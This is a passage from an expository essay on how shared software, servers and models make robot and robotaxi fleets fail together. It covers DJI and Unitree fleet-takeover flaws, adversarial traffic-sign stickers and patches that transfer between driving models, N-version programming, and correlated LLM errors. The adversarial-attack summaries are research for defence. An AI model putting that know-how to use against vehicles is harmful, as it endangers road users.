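Robotaxi assistants have limited power even when they have time and a working connection. An assistant who deals with one car at a time may have no authority over the fleet. If 20 assistants each see one car misread the same type of road sign, each may treat it as an isolated error, answer the car's question and move on. Stopping the flaw requires someone who can see all 20 cases together and restrict every car.

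### The same suggestion on every screen

A fleet that shares one controller can also make its human operators more alike, because they work with the same screens, instructions and training. When the controller misreads a scene, it may offer all of them the same wrong suggestion.

In a hypothetical example, two assistants judge the same 1,000 scenes. Without suggestions, each makes 50 mistakes. If those mistakes are independent, both assistants are wrong about the same 2.5 scenes on average. The controller then suggests an answer for each scene, and 20 of its suggestions are wrong. Each assistant accepts a wrong suggestion 40% of the time and makes mistakes in only 3% of the other scenes.

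| Per 1,000 scenes | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by each assistant | 50 | about 37 |
| Scenes that both get wrong | 2.5 | about 4 |

The controller's suggestions make each assistant more accurate on average, but they also make two assistants more likely to be wrong together. A second opinion therefore helps least when the controller is wrong. If 20 assistants saw a scene that the controller had misread, about eight would accept its wrong answer, while one would have made a mistake unaided. This example somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because some scenes are hard for everyone and unaided mistakes would overlap too.

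Researchers have measured part of this effect in medicine. Sánchez reports that doctors reading images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that training in how AI works did not stop wrong advice from misleading physicians. These results are for individual readers, and we only infer from them that two people's mistakes would overlap. How much the mistakes of robotaxi assistants overlap depends on how often the assistants accept a wrong suggestion.

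The colonoscopy studies give some idea of whether doctors' skills change in the same direction. The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell in several centres and among most of the doctors, as one would expect if the same tool had changed everyone's habits. In Norway, after the AI was removed, six doctors did worse than before, five did better and two did the same. But we can't tell from either pattern whether two doctors would miss the same growth.

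A company could measure the overlap by showing recorded scenes to several assistants, some with the controller's suggestion and some without, and counting how often they made the same mistake. It could also hide the suggestion until an assistant had answered. Sánchez similarly favours having doctors form their own view before consulting the AI, but presents this as a concept rather than a tested remedy. Each answer would take longer, which could be a serious problem when hundreds of cars need help at once.

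### The errors that automation prevents

These losses have to be weighed against the mistakes people make without automation. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, doctors using AI to read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The reading workload also fell by 44%. In a randomised trial of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

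This gain is larger than the loss in Poland. If both figures applied in one clinic, detection would rise by 14.4 percentage points with the AI on and fall by 6 with it off. Average detection would fall only if the AI was off for more than about 70% of procedures. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different hospitals, and the benefit may be smaller in everyday work. The experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing measurable from AI, so any loss of skill would leave them worse off overall.

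People can also make things worse by stepping in. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus. Hawley criticizes the Patriot but accepts that a high degree of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. A crew that trusted the machine too little and checked every decision could not keep up.

A clinic can switch off its AI for one patient, but a fleet's shared backend can fail for hundreds of machines at once. A small loss of operator skill could then affect all of them in the same hour.

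### What practice can restore

Manual skills seem to need good initial training and occasional practice, while diagnosis and planning need more frequent practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, she recommended simulators. A fairly simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions.

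Practice also has to cover the right problems. In the 747 experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. Those seven did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues think the training may have repeated a few familiar faults, so that pilots learned those faults instead of a general method for investigating a strange reading. With 16 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

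Hawley's account of the Patriot supports the first explanation. He recommends hands-on training with hard cases that make crews question the system, over a long enough period for them to learn when to trust it. Bainbridge similarly proposed training with events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Neither expected simulators to cover everything, since people can't program faults they haven't imagined. But operators can practise reasoning from incomplete information when their instructions don't cover the situation.

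A drill for remote assistants might replay a real scene with a wrong suggestion on the screen, or cut off the map and vehicle data halfway through. Drills would be safer in a simulator than on the live service. Bainbridge warned against making a working system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Assistants who suspected that any request might be a test could also waste time checking correct suggestions while real cars waited in the road.

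## How one attack can reach a whole fleet

As far as anyone has shown, the failures behind Waymo's recalls and the Wuhan stoppage were accidental. An attacker who knows about a latent defect can trigger it deliberately in many machines at once, which comes much closer to the worst case Scharre described.

Uniformity also makes attacks cheaper. Suppose it costs an attacker $100,000 to find a weakness in a robot, and $10 to use it on each robot. Attacking a single robot costs $100,010, but attacking 10,000 identical robots costs $20 per robot. If every robot had a different weakness, the attacker would have to spend $100,000 on finding each one, and few robots would be worth attacking. *Diversity as a Defense Strategy in Information Systems* (Bain, Faatz and colleagues) describes the same problem in ordinary computing, where attackers can concentrate on the few types of system in wide use.

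The maker has a similar advantage, because one repair can protect all 10,000 robots. Much therefore depends on who finds the weakness first and how quickly the repair reaches the robots.

### Shared accounts, keys and updates

Early in 2026, a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched live video from strangers' homes, switched on microphones and compiled floor plans.

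DroneXL (2026) traces the problem to the server that passed messages between the vacuums and their owners, not to a malfunction in the vacuums. The server checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer, but not which vacuum was his. DJI had encrypted the connection, which stops outsiders from reading messages in transit but doesn't stop a customer the server has already let in. His program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes.

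DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw itself in late January, that two researchers reported it afterwards, and that it has no evidence of anyone misusing customers' data. It repaired the servers on 8 and 10 February, and owners didn't have to do anything. But the first repair had not reached every server, so thousands of vacuums were still exposed when a company spokesperson said the problem was fixed. According to DroneXL, at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI later promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, without specifying which.

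The Romo had passed security certification in 2025. According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, one certificate confirmed that the product had no default passwords and could receive updates securely. A product can meet both requirements and still depend on a server that gives one customer access to everyone's machines.

A similar mistake would be more dangerous in a service that sends driving instructions. Waymo used central control to park its cars during the San Francisco blackout, and anyone who took over that control could stop the cars in traffic.

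The update channel would be an even more valuable target because it replaces the software on every machine. A false update that the cars accepted could spread as fast as Waymo's school-bus fix did. Manufacturers usually guard against this with a digital signature, which the machine checks before it installs anything. But the security of the whole fleet then depends on keeping the signing key secret. Neither the DJI case nor the robot cases below involved a false update, so they are evidence only about shared servers and keys.

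### A flaw that could spread from robot to robot

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots used the same built-in keys to protect the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. Anyone with those keys could connect, and a second flaw then gave them complete control of the robot.

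A hijacked robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over too, with no further human involvement. Security specialists call a flaw like this wormable. How far the attack spreads depends on how many nearby robots have the flaw.

Suppose each infected robot comes within range of four others before someone disconnects it. If all of them are vulnerable, one infected robot leads to 4 new infections in the first round, 16 in the second and 1,024 in the fifth. If half of the robots are immune, each infected robot infects two others on average, and the fifth round brings 32 new infections. The outbreak dies out only if more than three-quarters of the robots are immune, because each infected robot then infects fewer than one other on average. Real outbreaks slow down sooner because some of the robots in range are already infected.

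Buying both humanoids and four-legged robots from Unitree would not have protected a warehouse, because all four models had the flaw. The number of vulnerable robots is unknown. Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July, so they went public. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris had also warned that an attacker could stop a robot from installing new software, which would prevent it from receiving the fixes through the normal channel.

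Unitree responded much better to the next report. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how Olivier Laflamme spent about three months examining the G1 and found another way to take control of it. This time Unitree had made a mistake close to DJI's. Its cloud server was supposed to protect each robot's key, but it would unlock the key for any customer who asked, whether or not the robot was theirs.

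Unitree repaired the server within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed release that fixed the flaws in the robots' own software when Laflamme published his findings on 27 August. After the server repair, outsiders could no longer get the keys to other people's robots this way, but owners could still recover the keys to their own. If a company had many G1s on one account, someone who stole its password might therefore still be able to get the keys to all of them.

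Laflamme demonstrated the spread on only two robots in one room. This is good evidence that one robot can attack another, but nobody has shown how far an attack would spread through a real workplace.

### Altered signs

An attacker can also change what the cameras see without altering the software. Small changes to an image, sometimes hardly noticeable to people, can make a recognition model misread it. Researchers have tried this on traffic signs for years, mostly against academic models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first success against a commercial car's system.

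In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from top-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced stickers that earlier researchers had designed to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from recognition software, and drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, three times each. Two combinations, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% when the original researchers tested their stickers on unfamiliar academic recognition models.

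Memory may be part of the explanation. In three of the four cars, the system kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and removed it only when the car passed the sign's location. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to fool the system every time it could detect the sign, while creating a false sign requires only one success. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the car has ten independent chances to look, hiding a sign succeeds about 0.1% of the time and creating one about 99.9% of the time.

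But memory can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues tried six stickers on the car that didn't remember signs, and none fooled it. Two stickers fooled another car, even though it remembered signs.

A later test supports the prediction about false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove two commercial vehicles past doctored signs ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the runs, the vehicles displayed the sign the researchers wanted them to detect, such as a 5 km/h speed limit. The earlier test used different methods and cars, which may also help explain the difference in results.

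Wang and colleagues notified the maker of the vulnerable car and agreed not to identify the model, so drivers can't tell whether their car is affected or has since been fixed. Sign-recognition systems in these cars show the signs they detect to a human driver, who can ignore a mistake. A robotaxi may have a map of stop signs, but it has no driver to notice when both the map and the recognition system are wrong.

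A sticker on one road sign affects only the cars that pass it, far fewer than a compromised server could reach. But if every car in a fleet uses the same recognition model, the sticker may fool each one that passes until somebody removes it, and the attacker can print the same design for use in other cities.

### Whether a second model falls for the same trick

A second recognition model protects a fleet only if the inputs that fool the first model do not also fool the second. Researchers call it transfer when an attack built for one model works on another. Their results vary widely, but transfer seems strongest between closely related models.

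In *Off the Rails* (2026), researchers built image distortions for each of four driving planners and tested them on the other three. Almost none worked on a planner with a different kind of design, though some worked partially on planners in the same family. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), altered signs that fooled one recognition network caused the same mistake in some others up to 74% of the time. The signs were much less effective against one network, possibly because its structure differed from the others'.

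*Beyond Crash* (2026) considers a car whose software has changed since the attacker obtained a copy. It reports tests of a visual patch that was designed for one driving model and tried on two other versions, one of which had received additional training. The versions chose actions differently, but all used the same type of network to process images. The patch reached 100% on one measure of success and did about as well on another as it had against the original model. A software update may therefore leave an attack working if it keeps the part of the model that the attack exploits.

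*UniAda* (2026) reports that three attack methods transferred only weakly between two driving models, CILRS and CILR, so an attack designed for one model does not always work well on another. The paper also names techniques that might improve transfer, and an attacker could design an input to work against both models from the start.

An operator adding a second model has reason to choose one with a different structure, since a newer version of the first may offer little protection. How the two models are combined also matters. If each car runs both and stops whenever they disagree, an attacker who fools only one can still leave a line of cars stopped in the road.

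### The argument over software monoculture

Computer scientists were arguing about these dangers long before robotaxis existed, and they borrowed the word monoculture from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) warned that an attack developed on one machine would probably work on thousands of others. They acknowledged that identical computers behaved consistently and were easier to debug and maintain. They proposed keeping one program but having a computer automatically vary its internal details, so that each copy did the same job slightly differently.

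Forrest and colleagues tested random memory padding as a defence against buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, an attacker gives a program more data than it has reserved space for, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. The attacker has to know how the memory is arranged, so the researchers made the arrangement harder to predict. They modified a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, to add between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to certain blocks of memory. This defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program and had a negligible effect on speed in two other programs.

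In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called on governments to break Microsoft's monoculture in personal computing and make society less dependent on a single supplier. Worms such as Slammer had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. Geer and colleagues argued that spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns but are useless if one attack can reach them all. The report's publisher, a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, stated that the group had reached its conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at a security company after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

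Critics replied that a second system brings its own flaws. RedMonk (2003) pointed out that staff who had watched for weaknesses only in Windows would have to watch two systems. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, later criticised the monoculture argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that one system secured by experts was far safer than two run by less expert staff, and that two systems were "little better than one". In *Software Monoculture*, he added that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so variety can make it less secure.

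An invented example shows when each side is right. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each year of finding a serious weakness in any one system, independent of what they find in others. A fleet's machines can all run one system or be split equally between two. In the last row, the chance rises to 15% for each system because the security staff have to divide their time.

| Fleet | Chance that attackers can reach some machines | Chance that they can reach all | Average share within reach |
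|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two systems, equally well defended | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Two systems, less well defended | about 28% | about 2% | 15% |

Splitting a fleet between two systems makes a complete loss much less likely but a partial loss more likely. That tradeoff is good for a taxi service that can keep half its cars running, but bad for a fleet in which an attacker can use one compromised machine to reach the shared backend and, through it, all the others. Schneier's weakest-part argument applies to fleets with such a backend.

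### The variation that became standard

Automatic variation prevailed. Modern operating systems place programs at unpredictable addresses in memory, a technique known as address-space randomization. It was available for Linux and OpenBSD when Shacham, Page and colleagues examined it in *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, and in March 2006 Microsoft announced that it would add this kind of variation to Windows Vista. eWeek reported that Geer saw Microsoft's direction as "total vindication", though Microsoft was varying the copies of its own system rather than giving up its dominance. Birman and Schneider (2009) supported a similar compromise in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluding that a monoculture with automated diversity was a sensible defence.

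Randomising memory addresses makes an attack harder but does not always prevent it. Older 32-bit machines had so few possible addresses that Shacham and colleagues could break into a protected web server in 216 seconds on average. Newer machines have far more, but an attacker may find a way to learn the right one. Laflamme got past randomised memory on the Unitree G1 by using one flaw to reveal the address he needed to exploit another.

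Randomization also works against only some attacks. It would not have protected DJI's server, because Azdoufal gained access without needing to corrupt its memory. Nor can it correct a misread sign. Forrest and colleagues designed their method to keep every copy's output the same for the same input, so cars with different memory layouts would still all miss the same altered stop sign.

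## Whether differently built software fails differently

To protect a fleet against a wrong decision, engineers need programs that decide differently, not just copies with different memory layouts.

Identical backup computers do not protect against errors in the software they share. If a chip fails in one of a car's three identical computers, the other two can outvote it. But if the program they all run classes a closed lane as open, all three make the same mistake and the vote does not catch it. In 1978 computer scientists proposed N-version programming to address this problem. Several teams write programs from the same specification without consulting one another, every program receives the same input, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Interest stayed mostly within safety-critical work, and cost was a major obstacle because N versions cost around N times as much as one, according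 to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The argument for paying that much is that if each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only one input in a million.

### Why hard inputs defeat several versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled why multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs can give a badly wrong estimate of how often they fail together, even if the teams never meet. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

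Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all the inputs the system will receive gives

chance that two versions fail together = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance. Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

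Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a probability θ = 0.1 of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. The correlation ρ between their failures is about 0.1, compared with 1 for two copies of the same program.

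Voting still helps in this example, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. On a hard input, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single version. Voting therefore removes 72% of the failures, instead of the 99.7% it would remove under independence. If each hard input caused 60% of versions to fail instead of 10%, at least two of three would fail on about 65% of hard inputs, and voting would make the system slightly less reliable than a single version.

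This model assumes that all the teams work in similar ways. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller considered versions built by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the formula becomes

chance that both fail = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Ghanem (2026) explains this in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write and check software.

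In the example, if method A's hard inputs were all easy for method B, the two versions would never fail together. If half of A's hard inputs were also hard for B, both would fail on one input in 20,000. Versions that failed independently would fail together on one input in a million, and doing better than that is difficult because it requires an overlap of less than 1%. Two methods that seem very different may still overlap by more than 1%. For example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting a lidar, but thick fog hampers both.

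### Twenty-seven answers to one missile problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another.

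Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A program produced 241 yes-or-no outputs for each input, and one wrong output counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests, given how often each one failed. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

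About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Separating the students did not prevent shared faults, since the common faults the researchers analysed first all involved programs from both universities. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one point is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

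Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same tests. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the experiment. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight tests.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson describe their experiment as a test of one aspect of N-version programming, the statistical independence of failures. They did not conclude that the method never works.

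### The same problem for coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct programs. The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Each configuration wrote one program from the original specification, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests.

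| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | about 702 | about 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |

Most of the shared failures involved one mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake occurred in programs from several agents and in all three languages.

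Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Letting the three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages overstate how well voting worked against shared mistakes. The published totals almost exactly match what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. A randomly chosen program would then have a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, and a random group of three would have a 31% chance of including at least two of them, so voting would reduce failures on those tests by only about a sixth. Most of the improvement comes from outvoting a single program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the average before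 voting.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems and discarded the programs that failed basic tests. The remaining programs solved their problems completely 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five, a little under half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

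When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made only a small one. The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is discouraging for fleets, because latent defects tend to appear in such cases.

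Groups of programs from a single model were still more reliable overall, at 92% with three programs and 94% with five, probably because more of these groups came from the stronger models. The quality of the models may therefore matter more than their variety.

These experiments are good evidence that engineers should not multiply the failure rates of separate versions, and fairly good evidence that voting helps on average. Engineers can't apply the measured figures to a car, because the students' programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long and every test had one correct answer, whereas driving software is vastly larger and often has several acceptable choices. In the missile experiments, two programs also counted as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers, a disagreement that a voting system might notice.

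Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that differently built programs fail independently when failure rates must be extremely low. Showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours would take roughly a billion hours of testing, or about 114 years on a thousand test rigs running day and night.

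### What a machine does when its programs disagree

Knight and Leveson note that the Airbus A310 already used this kind of redundancy. Two programs on different microprocessors control its slats and flaps, the movable panels that give the wings extra lift at low speed. The system continuously compares the programs' outputs and disconnects after a short delay if they differ by more than a set threshold.

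With only two programs, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. That is enough on the A310, because backup procedures let the crew continue the flight and land safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and a disagreement between them turned the signals red.

Both systems need a second program and stop more often. If each program makes one mistake every 1,000 hours, at different times, the pair disconnects twice in 1,000 hours. If both make the same mistake, their outputs match and the comparison doesn't detect it.

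A robotaxi has no default as safe as a red signal. Driving decisions are also harder to compare than yes-or-no outputs. One planner may pass a parked lorry on the left and another on the right, and both may be correct, but a path halfway between them leads into the lorry. Comparison is more practical for narrower questions, such as whether a lane is closed or how far away an object is.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, studied this problem on a self-driving golf cart. The cart measured distance with both a lidar and a stereo camera, which compares two views of a scene. It had no third measurement to settle disagreements, so it relied mainly on the lidar and used the camera as a check. The check helps only if the camera is sometimes right when the lidar is wrong.

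A single error could also bring the cart to a complete halt. The software sometimes classified an object at a safe distance as too close, and the cart stopped after one brake signal. The proposed fix was to brake only after several brake signals in a row, which would prevent many needless stops but delay necessary ones.

### Voting in every car or dividing the fleet

An operator with three controllers could install all of them in every car and let them vote, or install each one in a third of the cars. These choices protect against different things. Suppose a new kind of road sign appears across a city, and each controller has an independent 10% chance of misreading it:

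| Arrangement | Average share of cars that misread the sign | Chance that some cars do | Chance that all cars do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller in every car | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three controllers voting in every car | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| A different controller in each third of the fleet | 10% | 27% | 0.1% |

Voting among three controllers makes each car more reliable, but every car carries the same three, so a sign that causes a wrong vote in one car causes it in all of them. Dividing the fleet among the controllers does not make the average car safer, but it greatly reduces the chance that every car fails at once.

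If a fleet is split into k equal groups, each with its own controller, a flaw in one controller can stop only 1/k of the cars, but the fleet has k sets of flaws. Suppose each controller has a 10% chance every year of a flaw that stops all its cars. In a fleet of 1,000 cars with one controller, all 1,000 would stop about once in ten years. With four controllers, 250 would stop about once in two and a half years. Both fleets average 100 stopped cars a year, but the number varies much less from year to year with four controllers. The average would be higher with four controllers if the operator could not test each of them as thoroughly as a single one.

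Where the operator puts each group also matters. If each of four cities uses a different controller, a flaw in one controller can stop every car in that city. If every city uses all four, the same flaw stops a quarter of the cars in each, and the rest can keep carrying passengers unless the stopped cars block them. But police and fire crews in every city would then have to learn how four kinds of car behave.

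Feldman and colleagues propose preventing robot stampedes by requiring a minimum number of independent systems, but this depends on the machines behaving differently. Different code is not enough, since the coding agents' programs made the same circle mistake in three languages. An operator can directly make machines behave differently by training them for different situations. Bloomfield and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a radio-controlled car, using one model for straight track, another for corners and a third to choose between them. In early offline tests, this worked significantly better than a single model, although the third model sometimes chose wrongly.

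In a team of robots, specialisation also makes it harder for one machine to replace another. A warehouse that needs eight of its ten identical robots can lose any two and keep working. But if five robots can only lift and five can only carry, and the work needs four of each, losing two lifters stops the work.

### Different brands with the same ingredients

An operator can divide a fleet by buying from several companies, but their products may be more alike than they appear. Ghanem's list of what suppliers can share includes training data, a base model (a general model that companies adapt for their own products) and the software tools around it. Changing the supplier usually changes the final stages of training and may change the base model, but much of the original training data may be the same.

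Even a small shared part can undo most of the benefit of using different controllers. In the fleet with four controllers, the chance of all four failing in the same year is 0.01% if their flaws are unrelated. If all four share a base model with a 4% annual chance of a flaw that stops every car, the chance is at least 400 times as high, at 4% or more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They tested 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On a second set of questions, given to 349 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

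Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But a Google model and one from the software company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought both would have gained almost no variety.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. If driving models follow the same pattern, the errors of different fleets could become more similar as their controllers improve. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the effect, because two models that both gave the right answer would then both be marked wrong.

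*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws, because forecasters can make similar errors when they face the same uncertainty. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any data or software. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

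An operator could train several models itself, but this may not help if they all learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by chance during training from those caused by gaps in the data. Retraining can correct the first kind, because another run may turn out differently. If the data contain no example of a situation, every model may fail on it, and the remedy is more data.

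Suppose one recorded scene in 10,000 shows a police officer directing traffic from behind a lorry. A dataset of 10,000 random scenes has a 37% chance of containing no such scene, and a dataset of 50,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the scene is missing, a second model trained on the same dataset would have the same gap as the first.

An operator can measure how much two controllers' failures overlap before it buys the second. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the two failed independently. If each controller misses 1% of the hazards in a set of recorded scenes, the expected rate of joint failure is 0.01%. If both miss 0.3%, the ratio is 30, and the second controller adds far less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

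The operator would have to repeat this measurement after updates. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test cases, the retrained network got 784 wrong that it had previously got right, so nearly half of its mistakes were new. A camera system that changed in this way could stop catching some of the lidar's errors, even as its average accuracy improved. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test whether this happens in a vehicle.

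Shape of Code notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write another version. Developers still have to test each version and check after every update that it differs from the others.

### When a better algorithm makes a group worse off

The arguments so far concern rare failures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can reduce the average quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong. In their model, two competing firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

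The theorem assumes that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should choose whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used human evaluators.

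For example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to a firm. A human evaluator ranks the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in a random order. The algorithm does the same but has a 53% chance of ranking them correctly. If both firms use humans, their two hires are worth 4.54 points in total on average. If both use the algorithm, the total is 4.53, because the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice without getting an independent ranking. Yet if only one firm switched back to a human, that firm would do worse on average.

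The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm's figure rises to 55%. The theorem shows only that at least one better algorithm will cause a loss.

Only part of this result applies to a fleet with one owner. The two firms end up with the worse arrangement because each considers only its own hire, but a single owner can compare the totals and choose whichever arrangement is better for the whole fleet. Most driving decisions also lack the competition the theorem requires. One car recognising a closed lane does not prevent another from recognising it, so giving every car the more accurate controller improves average performance.

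The argument is more relevant when machines choose from a limited supply, such as passengers, parking spaces or charging points. A second algorithm can then be useful even if it is slightly less accurate. But a single owner can often do better by assigning the choices centrally, as in the example of the two roads.

Separate robotaxi companies are closer to the theorem's two firms. Each might sensibly buy the most accurate controller on the market, which would leave all of a city's fleets with the same flaws. The result would be rare, shared failures rather than the everyday loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe, but it could arise in a similar way, because no company would bear all the harm from making the city's fleets more alike.

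## Leaving decisions to the machine and to people on the spot

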